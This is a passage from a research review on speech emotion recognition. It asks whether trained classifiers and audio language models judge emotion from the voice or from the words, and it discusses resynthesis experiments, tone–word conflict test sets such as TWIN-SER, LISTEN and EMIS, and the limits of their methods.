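The words were at a disadvantage in both studies. The clips last about five seconds, and there were only 410 for training. Zhou's team used English translations because they worked better than the original Dutch, but translation errors may have lowered the score. A current language model that read the whole dispute might do much better. The actors were improvising conflict, which may have made it easier to hear. On real calls to clinics, *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) found no clear difference between sound and transcripts when five audio language models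 were given the same instructions for detecting frustration.

### Toxic speech

Research on toxic speech, which includes insults, threats and hate speech, shows why a model given only audio may still depend on words. *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (2024) used a text classifier to label its training clips from their transcripts. An audio model that learns these labels well has probably learned to recognise toxic words from their sound.

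*ToxicTone* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used human listeners instead. At least four people labelled each of 52,062 Mandarin clips, and about a third of the clips were toxic. A general speech encoder scored an F1 of 60.9 out of 100, compared with 57.5 for transcripts and 48.0 for an encoder specialised in vocal emotion. Combining all three gave 64.2. Labelling every clip toxic would score 48.6, slightly more than the emotion encoder. Of the clips the emotion encoder flagged, 57% were toxic, compared with about a third of all clips, but it missed most of the toxic ones.

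The speech encoder's lead over the transcripts doesn't prove that tone matters more, because the encoder can pick up words too. The choice of clips also favoured sound. Almost all the clips that Luo and colleagues kept had transcripts that a text classifier had rated as toxic, which removed most of the easy contrasts in wording. Topic is another possible clue, since half the gaming clips were toxic. The researchers don't say whether they kept speakers separate.

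Listeners also identified where the toxicity came from. Combining sound and text worked best for angry and sarcastic tones, but transcripts alone worked best for a threatening tone. Only about 560 clips were labeled as having a threatening tone, so the result is tentative, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if a stern voice were mainly what made speech threatening.

In *Beyond Content*, Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) labelled 6,728 English clips as toxic only because of the voice. Their model recognised 92% to 98% of such clips in the sarcasm, horror and sexual content categories. However, to obtain toxic voices with harmless words, they had a speech synthesiser read sentences in the voices of suitable characters. If most of the clips in these categories are synthetic, a model could do well by recognising the synthesiser.

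## Do trained emotion classifiers use the voice or the words?

Classifiers trained to recognise emotion use both the voice and the words, in proportions that depend on what they predict. They judge how excited a speaker is almost entirely from the sound, but some of the most accurate ones rely heavily on the words to judge how pleasant the emotion is. The clearest evidence is still a 2022 experiment in which Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had an unemotional synthetic voice read the words of podcast clips.

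### The neutral resynthesis experiment

In *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2022) trained several versions of the speech encoders wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT to predict listeners' ratings in the MSP-Podcast corpus. On arousal and dominance, the best models did about as well as older designs. On valence, they improved agreement with listeners by 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Earlier research had found valence easier to predict from words than from sound, so the researchers suspected that the encoders were picking up the words and designed their experiment to test this.

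The measure of agreement is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). Let ρ be the ordinary correlation between the model's ratings and the listeners' ratings, μ₁ and μ₂ the averages of the two sets, and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations. Then:

CCC = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / [σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²]

Unlike a correlation, the CCC falls if the model's ratings are generally too high, too low or too bunched together. A model whose ratings are always exactly one standard deviation above the listeners' has a correlation of 1 but a CCC of 0.67. A model that gives every clip the same rating has a CCC of 0.

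Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested two versions of a wav2vec 2.0 classifier. Emotion training adjusted most of the encoder in the fine-tuned version, but only a final layer in the frozen one.

| Version | Voice | Arousal | Dominance | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Original | 0.745 | 0.635 | 0.634 |
| Fine-tuned | Neutral synthetic | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.386 |
| Frozen | Original | 0.696 | 0.400 | 0.592 |
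| Frozen | Neutral synthetic | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.015 |

Agreement on dominance collapsed along with agreement on arousal, but the fine-tuned model kept much of its agreement on valence. Despite the errors in the transcripts, it scored 0.386 on valence, about the same as a leading earlier system had scored on the original recordings (0.377).

Transcription errors and an unfamiliar voice both lower the 0.386 figure. In the original clips, the words and the voice also often convey similar valence, so the model could get the same information from either. The ratio of 0.386 to 0.634, about 61%, is therefore not a measure of how much of the model's valence information comes from the words.

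The frozen version's scores for valence and dominance are puzzling. The researchers write that fine-tuning was crucial for good valence predictions, yet the frozen version scored almost as well as the fine-tuned one on valence and much worse on dominance. The two scores, 0.592 and 0.400, may have been swapped. If they are correct as printed, the frozen version predicted valence nearly as well without making measurable use of the words. The fine-tuned model would still be using the words, but would gain little from them.

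In *Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues (2023) ran a large set of behavioural tests on eleven models and concluded that models with high scores might be relying on shortcuts such as the sentiment of the text.

### Using words without understanding the sentence

A classifier can respond to individual words without registering their combined meaning. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested this with simple sentences from a toolkit for checking text models, such as "That was an excellent flight". They had the neutral voice read single words, the same words in sentences, and negated versions of the sentences. The table shows the fine-tuned model's average valence rating, from 0 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant).

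| Kind of word | Alone | In a sentence | In a negated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative ("dreadful") | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.372 |
| Neutral ("commercial") | 0.509 | 0.565 | 0.450 |
| Positive ("excellent") | 0.588 | 0.692 | 0.509 |

The model clearly distinguished pleasant words from unpleasant ones. But negation lowered its rating in all three rows, including the first, where it should have raised it because a flight that was not dreadful is better than one that was. Only the drop for neutral words was statistically significant, so the drop for negative phrases could be chance. Even so, the ratings gave no evidence that the model treated "not" as reversing a complaint. Adding "really" or "somewhat" made no clear difference.

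The likely source is a pattern in the training data. Clips with more negations tended to have lower valence ratings (correlation −0.142). The link is weak, accounting for about 2% of the variation in the ratings, but the model seems to have learned it. On real podcast clips, the model tended to rate valence too low when speakers used more negations. A probe could also recover the number of negations with 70% less error from the fine-tuned encoder than from the frozen one.

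These findings fit together well, but the researchers offer their explanation as a hypothesis. Retraining the model on clips in which negations are equally common at every level of valence, then checking whether "not dreadful" still lowers its rating, would be a firmer test.

A classifier that uses the words is taking a lexical shortcut only if someone presents its valence score as a measure of tone. But treating every "not" as negative is a poor rule even for judging the words, because it confuses reassurance with complaint.

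### Later comparisons of words and sound

Studies from 2025 confirm that emotion classifiers given only transcripts can nearly match, and sometimes beat, models that receive the sound. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* compares two systems on MELD, a collection of clips from the television series *Friends*, labeled with seven emotion categories. One system transcribed the speech with Whisper and passed the text to a language encoder. The other passed the audio to a large version of wav2vec 2.0. Both encoders were kept frozen, and each fed its output to the same kind of small classifier.

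The words-only system scored 51.5 out of 100 and the audio system 49.3, on a version of F1 that gives more weight to common emotions. With the dataset's own transcripts instead of Whisper's, the words-only score rose to 60.9, so transcription errors had lowered it by 9.4 points, much more than the 2.2-point gap between the two systems. The comparison doesn't fully separate words from voice, because the audio encoder may also have extracted some of the words. The paper acknowledges that a words-only system would fail on RAVDESS, whose actors speak the same sentences in every emotion.

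A larger comparison includes models that could hardly have used the words. Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025) trained 43 audio models and seven text models under fixed conditions in *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*. On MSP-Podcast, the models labelled clips as angry, happy, sad or neutral. The score is the share of each emotion's clips labelled correctly, averaged over the four emotions, so guessing gives 0.25.

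| Model | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | GeMAPS vocal measurements | 0.479 |
| EfficientNet, first trained on photographs | Sound | 0.537 |
| Llama 2 | Automatic transcript | 0.564 |
| HuBERT, large version | Sound | 0.570 |
| wav2vec 2.0, already trained on emotion ratings | Sound | 0.609 |

A model scores well above chance with either the vocal measurements alone or the transcript alone. Further tuning raised the wav2vec 2.0 model's score to 0.650, but the researchers chose its best settings using the test results and did not tune the text models in the same way, so the scores in the table are a fairer comparison.

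Llama 2 gave the same answer as wav2vec 2.0 on 56% of clips and as EfficientNet on 45%. The researchers think this is because wav2vec 2.0 captures the words and EfficientNet does not. Their explanation fits the resynthesis result, but the agreement rates are weak evidence by themselves, because a more accurate model tends to agree more often with any other competent model.

The best encoders also use the voice. The researchers tested their podcast-trained models on EMO-DB, whose fixed German sentences can't reveal the emotion, and wav2vec 2.0 still scored 0.806 and HuBERT 0.756. EMO-DB's emotions are acted, which makes them easier to recognise than natural ones, but the models must have recognised them from the sound.

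Words can also carry information about emotion even when speakers have a very limited vocabulary, as in recordings of German children interacting with a robot. Text models scored up to 0.667 at separating negative from other speech in these recordings, compared with 0.692 for the best audio model before tuning and 0.5 for guessing. The researchers suspect that the children said systematically different things in different moods.

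Newer designs were not reliably better in this study. Among the audio models, the correlation between design year and podcast score was only 0.05. However, the study did not include audio language models, and results varied greatly with the training settings.

### Which vocal cues matter most

When a classifier does use the voice, pitch and loudness are among its most useful cues. Kaloga and Kodrasi (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Emotion Recognition*, started with 6,373 measurements of each clip. They trained four kinds of conventional classifier on six datasets in four languages, always testing on new speakers, then combined the classifiers' importance scores to rank the measurements. Classifiers retrained on only the top 6% matched or exceeded the average accuracy achieved with all the measurements.

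The measurements come from 65 basic properties of the sound, each summarised in many ways, such as its average or spread. Sixteen of these properties accounted for half of the measurements finally selected. Pitch ranked first, and an estimate of perceived loudness was near the top. The sixteen also included a second measure of energy, the harmonics-to-noise ratio and several measures of spectral balance.

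This ranking covers more models and languages than most earlier ones, but it only describes which cues helped these classifiers. The researchers did not edit the cues to see whether predictions changed. A lower-ranked cue may still carry information, because related measurements can substitute for each other. The ranking also can't show whether pitch matters more than the words, because all the inputs were acoustic and most of the datasets use fixed, emotionally neutral sentences.

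Encoders may represent these cues unevenly. In a replication study, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained simple probes to estimate vocal measurements from seven encoders' vectors. For the best emotion model, the probe's estimates correlated at 0.96 with average pitch and 0.53 with average loudness, but only 0.24 with variation in pitch. This may be a weakness because a lively voice and a flat one can have the same average pitch.

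The high figure for average pitch is less impressive than it looks because the test recordings came from five men and five women, and an encoder that mainly distinguished male from female voices would predict average pitch quite well. The figures are also averages over all layers, so the figure for pitch variation, 0.24, may be higher in some layers.

### Does turning up the volume change the prediction?

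If loudness helps a classifier recognise excitement, a listener might expect a recording to score higher on arousal when someone turns up the volume. For classifiers built on wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, this should not happen. Wagner and colleagues explain that these encoders expect a waveform with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Software therefore adjusts each sample of the recording before the network receives it:

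adjusted sample = (sample − average) / standard deviation

Doubling the volume doubles every term on the right, so the result doesn't change. As long as the louder copy isn't distorted, the network receives the same input and must give the same answer. This may also help explain why probes recover loudness less well than pitch.

The adjustment removes only the overall volume level. A classifier of this kind can still react strongly to shouting, because a shout differs from a murmur in more than volume.

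Classifiers that use measured features differ because many of those features change with volume, so their developers have to decide whether to keep the original level. *Real-time Speech Emotion Recognition Based on Syllable-Level Feature Extraction* (2022) argues for keeping it, on the grounds that amplitude is important for predicting arousal, and accepts some error from the distance between speaker and microphone. *Emotion Recognition in Low-Resource Settings* (2019) instead describes equalising the volume of every clip to keep differences in distance from affecting the model.

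A model that keeps the original recording level could mistake someone leaning towards the microphone for someone getting excited. In an open space, halving the distance from mouth to microphone raises the recorded level by about 6 decibels, far more than the 1 decibel by which Van Zant and Berger's speakers raised their voices to persuade. Equalising the level avoids this mistake but also removes a real sign of excitement.

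Wagner and colleagues tested robustness to background noise, sped-up segments and a change of volume. Their encoder-based models withstood the alterations better than an older type of network. But the volume change was a fade of 2% per second, which adds up to about 2 decibels over the longest podcast clips. In the study by Anikin and colleagues, speakers trying to sound aggressive became 15.5 decibels louder, so the fade is a weak test of how a model treats a raised voice.

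A more informative test would separate vocal effort from volume. An actor could murmur and shout the same sentence, and researchers could play each version to the model at low and high volume. If the model predicted high arousal for the shout at both volumes, it would be responding to vocal effort. If it predicted high arousal for both loud recordings, including the murmur, it would be responding to volume.

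### When tone and words conflict

In most of the recordings above, either the words and the voice agree or the words are neutral. Two papers from 2026 test classifiers on clips where the words and the voice conflict. *When Tone and Words Disagree* (Huang, Lv and colleagues, January) introduces a test set called CASE, and *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, September) describes one called TWIN-SER.

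These appear to be the same test set under two names. The teams overlap, both sets have 378 clips made in the same way, and the encoders' scores are identical to two decimal places. The September paper therefore extends the January one but does not independently replicate it.

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to help write short lines and scenarios for the clips in Chinese and English. In one, a soldier says "Mom, Dad I love you" in a frightened voice before a suicide mission. In another, an office worker gloomily says "I love it. Another spreadsheet." A speech synthesiser produced the lines in 21 voices, and twelve experts discarded clips in which the intended emotion was weak or unclear. The correct label is always the emotion in the voice. In 109 clips, the words are neutral, so they don't sharply contradict the voice.

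For each encoder, the researchers froze the network, averaged its vectors over each clip and trained a small classifier on about 66 hours of emotional speech from six datasets. The table shows the percentage of clips each classifier labelled correctly. The classifiers were trained on ESD but on none of the other datasets in the table. Only TWIN-SER has deliberate conflict between the voice and the words.

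| Encoder | ESD | TWIN-SER | Emo-Emilia | EMOVO (Italian) | EMO-DB (German) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 80.1 | 32.9 | 34.4 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
| WavLM | 77.4 | 34.2 | 35.6 | 30.7 | 64.2 |
| Whisper | 84.5 | 47.3 | 50.5 | 43.1 | 68.8 |
| CLAP | 60.0 | 34.5 | 24.9 | 34.6 | 43.3 |
| Emotion2Vec | 51.4 | 31.5 | 52.8 | 33.5 | 71.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 21.8 | 25.6 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 25.4 |
| MingTok-Audio | 29.9 | 29.2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 37.3 |
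| VibeVoice | 37.6 | 30.0 | 19.4 | 22.5 | 28.7 |
| EnCodec | 28.7 | 24.5 | 15.6 | 24.7 | 29.1 |

Peng and colleagues attribute the fall from ESD to TWIN-SER (47 percentage points for HuBERT and 37 for Whisper) to the conflict between tone and words. But HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper did almost as badly on Emo-Emilia and slightly worse on EMOVO, which were not designed to make tone and words conflict. Much of the fall may therefore come from unfamiliar speakers, languages and recordings. Familiar voices may also have inflated the ESD scores, since *Beyond Accuracy* reports that published models lose between 6.9 and 63.1 points when tested on new speakers.

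The evidence that conflict between words and tone itself lowers accuracy is stronger for Emotion2Vec, an encoder designed for emotion. It scored 53% on Emo-Emilia and 71% on EMO-DB but only 31% on TWIN-SER. The synthetic voices in TWIN-SER could partly explain the low score, and Emotion2Vec also scored only 34% on EMOVO, which has no such conflict. To isolate the effect of conflict, the researchers would need the same synthetic voices to speak matching lines too, such as "I love it" in a delighted tone.

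Whisper's result also does not fit well with the explanation that the literal words mislead it. In the test, the emotion in the voice always differs from the emotion in the words, so a perfect reader who ignored the voice would score zero. Whisper was trained to transcribe speech, but its encoder gave the best score in the table, 47%, so its vectors must contain a lot of information about the voice. Neither paper reports how often the wrong answers matched the emotion in the words, which would show whether the models were following the words or failing to recognise the tone.

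### Why audio tokenisers scored low everywhere

MingTok-Audio, VibeVoice and EnCodec are audio tokenisers, networks that compress speech into a form from which other software can rebuild the sound. They are used mainly for speech synthesis and audio editing. Their scores were barely lower on TWIN-SER than on ESD, with MingTok-Audio's falling from 29.9% to 29.2%. They had little accuracy to lose, so the small drops are not evidence of robustness. Always answering "sad" would score 22% on TWIN-SER.

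In ESD and RAVDESS, speakers repeat the same sentences in different emotions, so the words don't help any model identify the emotion. HuBERT's 80% on ESD must have come from the sound. Peng and colleagues suggest that tokenisers do badly on ordinary datasets because they capture only the voice and cannot use the words, but that doesn't explain the results on ESD or RAVDESS.

A more plausible reason is that the tokenisers preserve the voice in a form that a small classifier can't easily use. The details needed to rebuild a trembling voice may be spread across many short moments, and averaging the vectors over the clip could remove them.

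### A model with two paths

Both papers propose a two-path model that combines the Whisper encoder, which is meant to supply the words, with the MingTok-Audio tokeniser, which is meant to supply the voice. Huang and colleagues called it FAS, and the September paper renames it DAS.

Each path produces a long sequence of vectors, which the model shortens by averaging them in groups of five. It then keeps the 16 largest vectors from Whisper and the 8 largest from MingTok-Audio. A vector's size is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The researchers treat this size, which is not the loudness of the speech, as a sign of emotional intensity. Finally, an attention mechanism learns how much weight to give each of the 24 vectors, combines them into two summaries and passes their average to a classifier.

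This model labelled 59.4% of the conflict clips correctly, 12 points more than Whisper alone. It also did well on ESD, with 87.3%. On Emo-Emilia and EMO-DB it scored 51.1% and 68.1%, about the same as Whisper, so its gain over Whisper did not extend to unfamiliar speech without conflict. No model in the comparison correctly identified any of the 61 clips labelled as fear or disgust.

The advantage is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose how many vectors to keep partly by comparing results on the conflict clips. Other settings gave between 55.2% and 58.6%, still well above Whisper. The reported score of 59.38% also doesn't match a whole number of clips out of 378. It does match 228 out of 384, so the scores may come from a slightly different version of the test set.

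It is less clear that separating the words from the voice produced the gain.

| Version | Score on conflict clips |
|---|---|
| Whisper alone, averaged | 47.3% |
| Both paths, simply joined | 53.7% |
| Both paths, vectors chosen at random | 55.5% |
| Both paths, attention over all vectors | 56.0% |
| Full model | 59.4% |

With fewer than 400 clips, each score has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Some of the gain could also come from better use of Whisper rather than from adding the tokeniser. The most useful missing comparison is with a model that selects and weights Whisper's vectors in the same way but has no second path, which would help separate the two effects.

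Two further results cast doubt on the idea that one path represents the words and the other the voice. When Peng and colleagues replaced Whisper with CLAP, an encoder trained on pairs of sounds and descriptions, adding MingTok-Audio lowered the score from 34.5% to 33.9%. When they kept 32 of the tokeniser's vectors instead of 8, the full model's score fell to 55.2%. They suggest that the additional vectors brought in misleading vocal cues, but the voice determines the correct answer on these clips. The two paths may complement each other in some other way.

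### Arousal, dominance and valence

The evidence that classifiers use the voice is strongest for arousal. Their arousal predictions collapse when a neutral voice reads the words, and they also change with the delivery. *Cross-speaker Emotion Transfer by Manipulating Speech Style Latents* (2023) describes a synthesiser with an adjustable strength of emotion. As the researchers increased the strength, a classifier trained on MSP-Podcast predicted higher arousal for angry and happy speech and lower arousal for sad speech. The synthesiser changed several vocal properties at once, so this doesn't show which of them mattered.

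The same cues are less useful for telling one excited emotion from another. *BERSting at the Screams* (2025) reports that, in a collection of shouted and ordinary speech, the voice differed more between high-arousal and low-arousal emotions than between emotions within each group. A classifier that relies on the differences between the two groups may therefore recognise agitation but fail to distinguish fury from delight.

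Predictions of dominance also depended on the sound in the resynthesis experiment, but it is less certain that the models distinguish dominance from arousal. Derington and colleagues expect anger to score high on both and sadness to score low on both, so a model could do well on many clips by predicting both from vocal force. Fear would be a better test, because it combines high arousal with low dominance.

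Valence scores are the easiest to misread because they can reflect both the voice and the words. The adjustable synthesiser also raised predicted valence when it made happy speech more intense. In the fine-tuned podcast model, predicted valence also depends on pleasant and unpleasant words, and apparently on how often a speaker says "not". That model could miss a threat like "You should think about your family" in a calm voice, because the delivery would be unlikely to raise predicted arousal and the sentence has no unpleasant word to lower predicted valence.

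## Do audio language models listen to the voice or read the words?

When the words and the voice suggest different emotions, audio language models mostly follow the words, even when told to judge only the voice. Two tests from October 2025 showed this for models released in 2024 and 2025. Many models tested in 2026 can recognise a strongly emotional voice when the words are neutral, but emotional wording still affects their judgements of the voice far more than a mildly emotional delivery does. Live voice systems that recognise distress may still act on the words.

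### LISTEN: four combinations of words and voice

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* introduces LISTEN, a set of 7,939 multiple-choice questions about emotion, built from existing speech collections. It has four conditions. In the first, actors speak neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with various emotions. In the second, the words and the voice express the same emotion. In the third, which uses sarcastic clips from television, the words and the voice conflict. The fourth uses laughs, sighs and other sounds without words. In the first three conditions, the models receive the transcript, the sound or both.

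The table shows the percentage of correct answers from sound alone. The "shuffled" columns give the chance baseline described earlier, which is the accuracy expected from shuffling a model's own answers among the clips.

| Model | Neutral words | Neutral words, shuffled | Conflicting words | Conflicting words, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 34.0 | 10.9 | 38.5 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29.3 | 11.3 | 37.4 | 26.7 |
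| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 | 11.5 | 36.0 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 10.7 | 35.8 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 12.8 | 36.9 | 22.5 |
| Uniform guessing | 12.5 | – | 10.0 | – |
| Always the commonest label | 16.9 | – | 39.0 | – |

With neutral words, four of the five models did clearly better than any baseline, so they must have got some information from the voice. Baichuan-Omni did slightly worse than a program that always gives the most common label.

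With conflicting words, no model beat that program, but at least one still drew on the clips. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 35.8%, yet shuffling its answers would lower this to 15.5%, so they depended heavily on the clip. Baichuan-Omni scored almost the same, but it would have got 31.0% with its answers shuffled, just from how often it used each label.

The shuffled baseline can't show whether a model used the voice or the words, and sarcasm is often obvious from the words. In an example on the LISTEN project website, a speaker says of a party that "hearing about that never gets old!" A reader could guess the intended emotion without hearing the voice. The labels may also reflect more than the voice, since the original clips include video and come from stories with a plot. The transcript scores can't settle the question either, because LISTEN grades them against the literal emotion of the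 words and grades the audio against the intended emotion.

When words and voice agreed, sound was not much more useful than a transcript. Qwen3-Omni scored 42.4% from sound and 38.7% from text, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% from sound and 36.6% from text. However, *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* cautions that LISTEN's labels for the text questions may not reflect the sentiment of the transcript.

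Models also answered "neutral" too often when the words were neutral. LISTEN attributes this to reliance on the words, and one result supports that explanation: Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.8% when it received the neutral transcript along with the sound. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 34.9% to 41.7% with the same change. The models also tended to answer "neutral" to laughs and sighs, which have no words, and scored only 15.7% to 22.7% on them. "Neutral" may therefore be what a model answers when it fails to recognise an emotion. Some of the questions about these sounds were also confusing, such as one on the website that asks about the "literal meaning of this statement" when the clip contains only laughter.

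*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026), a follow-up, reports that adding acoustic measurements to the prompt improved accuracy on LISTEN in most settings. This suggests that models can use vocal information more easily when it is written down.

### EMIS: the same sentence in four tones

Corrêa and colleagues tested conflict between words and tone more directly with EMIS, the set of synthetic clips on which Audio Flamingo 3 followed the words completely in one condition. GPT-4.5 wrote 104 sentences. Some name an emotion ("I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!"), some only imply one ("I can't stop smiling after our date last night") and others are neutral. Three speech synthesisers each spoke every sentence in angry, happy, neutral and sad tones copied from human recordings, producing 1,248 clips.

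The researchers told four audio language models to judge only the tone of voice and ignore the meaning of the words. They also tested a conventional emotion classifier for comparison. The ranges below cover the three synthesisers.

| Model | Words name an emotion: matches voice | Words name an emotion: matches words | Words imply an emotion: matches voice | Words imply an emotion: matches words |
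|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 26% | 96–97% | 25–30% | 89–92% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 25–29% | 94–100% | 30–38% | 66–83% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 26% | 97–99% | 29–30% | 69–76% |
| SALMONN | 27–29% | 80–90% | 26–33% | 21–30% |
| Conventional classifier | 48–53% | 27–31% | 46–53% | 31–33% |

When the words named an emotion, the audio language models matched the emotion in the voice close to 25% of the time, which is the rate a model would get by following only the words.

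When the words only implied an emotion, SALMONN's answers matched the words much less often, but they didn't match the voice any more often. It answered "neutral" for 71% to 92% of the neutral sentences. It may answer "neutral" unless it detects a word such as "happy" or "angry", which would require very little understanding of the sentence.

### How strongly the answers depended on each cue

Corrêa and colleagues summarised these results with Cramér's V, which measures how closely two sets of categories are associated. To calculate it for the voice, they counted how often the models gave each answer to each tone. They compared these counts with the ones expected if answers and tones were unrelated:

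χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The sum covers all 16 combinations of tone and answer. Because χ² grows with the number of answers, Cramér's V adjusts for it:

V = √(χ² / [n(k − 1)])

Here n is the number of answers (4,978) and k is the number of emotions (4). V is 0 if the answers are unrelated to the tone and 1 if each tone always produces its own distinct answer. The calculation for the words is the same.

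V was 0.08 for the voice and 0.65 for the words. If the four emotions were equally common and wrong answers were spread evenly among the other three, the answers would match the emotion in the voice 31% of the time and the emotion in the words 74% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Both associations were statistically significant, but with almost 5,000 answers, even a very weak association can be significant.

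Cramér's V measures association, not accuracy. A model that always swapped happy and sad but made no other mistakes would have a V of 1 while getting half of these clips wrong. The figures also pool four models that differ considerably, as SALMONN's results show.

### Was the test fair?

The most serious objection to EMIS is that the tone of its clips is often unclear. Listeners recognised the intended tone in 71% of real recordings, but in only 39%, 58% and 62% of the clips from the three synthesisers. The conventional classifier got only about half right, although the researchers had trained it on recordings from the same collection that supplied the tones. A model that can't tell the tone might reasonably rely on the words instead.

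But unclear tone doesn't explain the whole result. When the words named an emotion, the audio language models matched the voice only 26% to 27% of the time, even on the synthesiser whose tones people recognised best. The conventional classifier got 48% of the same clips right, so the clips contained information about tone that the language models barely used.

Corrêa and colleagues also used only one prompt, and another might have produced better answers. In *DEAF*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried a different prompt on the 936 EMIS clips with conflicting cues. They asked seven models an open question about the emotional tone of the speaker's voice, and a separate language model graded the answers. No model was right more than 14.6% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.7% and GPT-4o-Audio 0.4%.

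These scores can't be compared directly with the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because the models could give any answer. In one run, 65% of GPT-4o-Audio's answers matched the words and 34% matched neither the words nor the voice. People scored 51.7% on a sample of 100 clips, but they chose from a list and often disagreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35). So the experiment can't show exactly how far the models lag behind people, but the models still tended to follow the words under a different prompt.

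Text in the prompt also strongly influenced GPT-4o-Audio's answers. When the prompt stated the correct emotion, the model gave that emotion 93.6% of the time, so it wasn't generally refusing to answer. When Xiong and colleagues instead added a false description that agreed with the spoken words, the model followed the text 99.7% of the time.

A test can also ask the model to report both cues instead of choosing between them. *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* did this with synthetic speech based on sentences from Reddit. Four models had to name the emotion in the voice and say whether the words were positive, neutral or negative. When a sad voice spoke positive words, no model got both right more than 2% of the time. When the voice was angry instead, Audio Flamingo 3 got both right 44% of the time, but GPT-audio-mini never did. By majority vote, three listeners identified the intended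 vocal emotion in 64.6% of 150 clips, though two of them were among the paper's authors.

Finally, conflicts this stark may be rare in ordinary speech. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) looked for existing mismatches in three collections of acted, television and spontaneous speech. They rated the words for valence, arousal and dominance with a dictionary and the sound with a wav2vec 2.0 classifier, then scored mismatch by how far apart the two ratings were. These scores correlated at 0.65 with people's judgements of mismatch.

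Given both the sound and the transcript, OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 made more errors on mismatched clips in all three collections, even after Jing and Laban controlled for the emotion each clip expressed. Mismatch is therefore a problem in existing recordings too, but this result doesn't show that the model followed the words over the voice. The mismatch score is also imperfect, because classifiers of this kind partly use the words to judge valence.

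Because of these objections, we can't say precisely how well the 2024 and 2025 models recognise tone. But the objections don't overturn the finding that explicit emotional words determined most of the models' answers on EMIS, even when listeners could usually identify the tone. LISTEN is weaker evidence of this because its sarcastic clips don't cleanly separate words from tone, but it shows that the models recognised vocal emotion poorly when the words were neutral.

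### Do newer models use the voice more?

Some models listen to the voice when the vocal cue is strong. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) played models recordings of people speaking the same sentences in seven styles, such as happy, sad, laughing and whispering. They asked the models to describe the tone, then sorted the descriptions into categories. Qwen2-Audio was right 19.7% of the time and the newer Qwen2.5-Omni 53.7%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 94% of the whispers, compared with 1% for Qwen2-Audio, but only 30% of the sad recordings and 4% of the confused ones, so much of its advantage came from styles that are easy to hear.

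Commercial models from 2026 also do better than chance, but not by a wide margin. For *VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), 52 contributors performed short scripts in different emotions, and a reviewer discarded unclear performances. Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the correct emotion out of seven for 44.3% of the 280 clips, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus for 37.9% and GPT Realtime 2 for 27.9%. Together, the six systems tested answered "neutral" 45% of the time, although only one clip in seven was neutral.

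The 14.3% expected from guessing may be too low a baseline. Each script was written to suit three of the seven emotions, so someone who read only the words might rule out the other four and guess correctly a third of the time. Debaupte and colleagues did not test a model on the scripts alone. Gemini's score is high enough that it probably used the voice, but GPT Realtime 2's is not.

The clearest comparison of words and voice in newer models is *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026). The researchers wrote neutral and frustrated versions of 353 requests to an assistant, then used a synthesiser to speak each version in both a neutral and a frustrated voice. They asked eight models to ignore the content and label the voice as neutral or frustrated.

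The table shows how much the share of clips labelled "frustrated" rose with frustrated words and with a frustrated voice, measured separately. The last column shows how often the models gave that label to clips of real actors speaking neutral sentences in a very angry voice.

| Model | Effect of frustrated words | Effect of frustrated voice | Detected strong acted anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +71 points | +1.4 points | 92% |
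| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +75 points | +0.9 points | 75% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | +62 points | +3.4 points | 96% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | +64 points | +1.4 points | 95% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | +66 points | +0.5 points | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | +70 points | +0.9 points | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | +41 points | +0.7 points | 73% |
| MiMo-Audio | +65 points | +1.1 points | 97% |

Seven of the eight models usually detected the strong anger and never mistook a neutral recording for an angry one, so they can judge a voice when the words are neutral. But when neutral words were spoken with only mild frustration, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the clips "frustrated".

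People did better than the models, though the task was hard for them too. Ten listeners heard 15-second excerpts and gave the right label 65.3% of the time, while the models scored 48% to 50% on the same excerpts. The comparison between words and voice is somewhat uneven, because the rewritten words were noticeably impatient while the change in the voice was subtle. A stronger change in the voice would probably have had a larger effect. But that difference can't explain why frustrated words affected the models so much when they were supposed to ignore the words.

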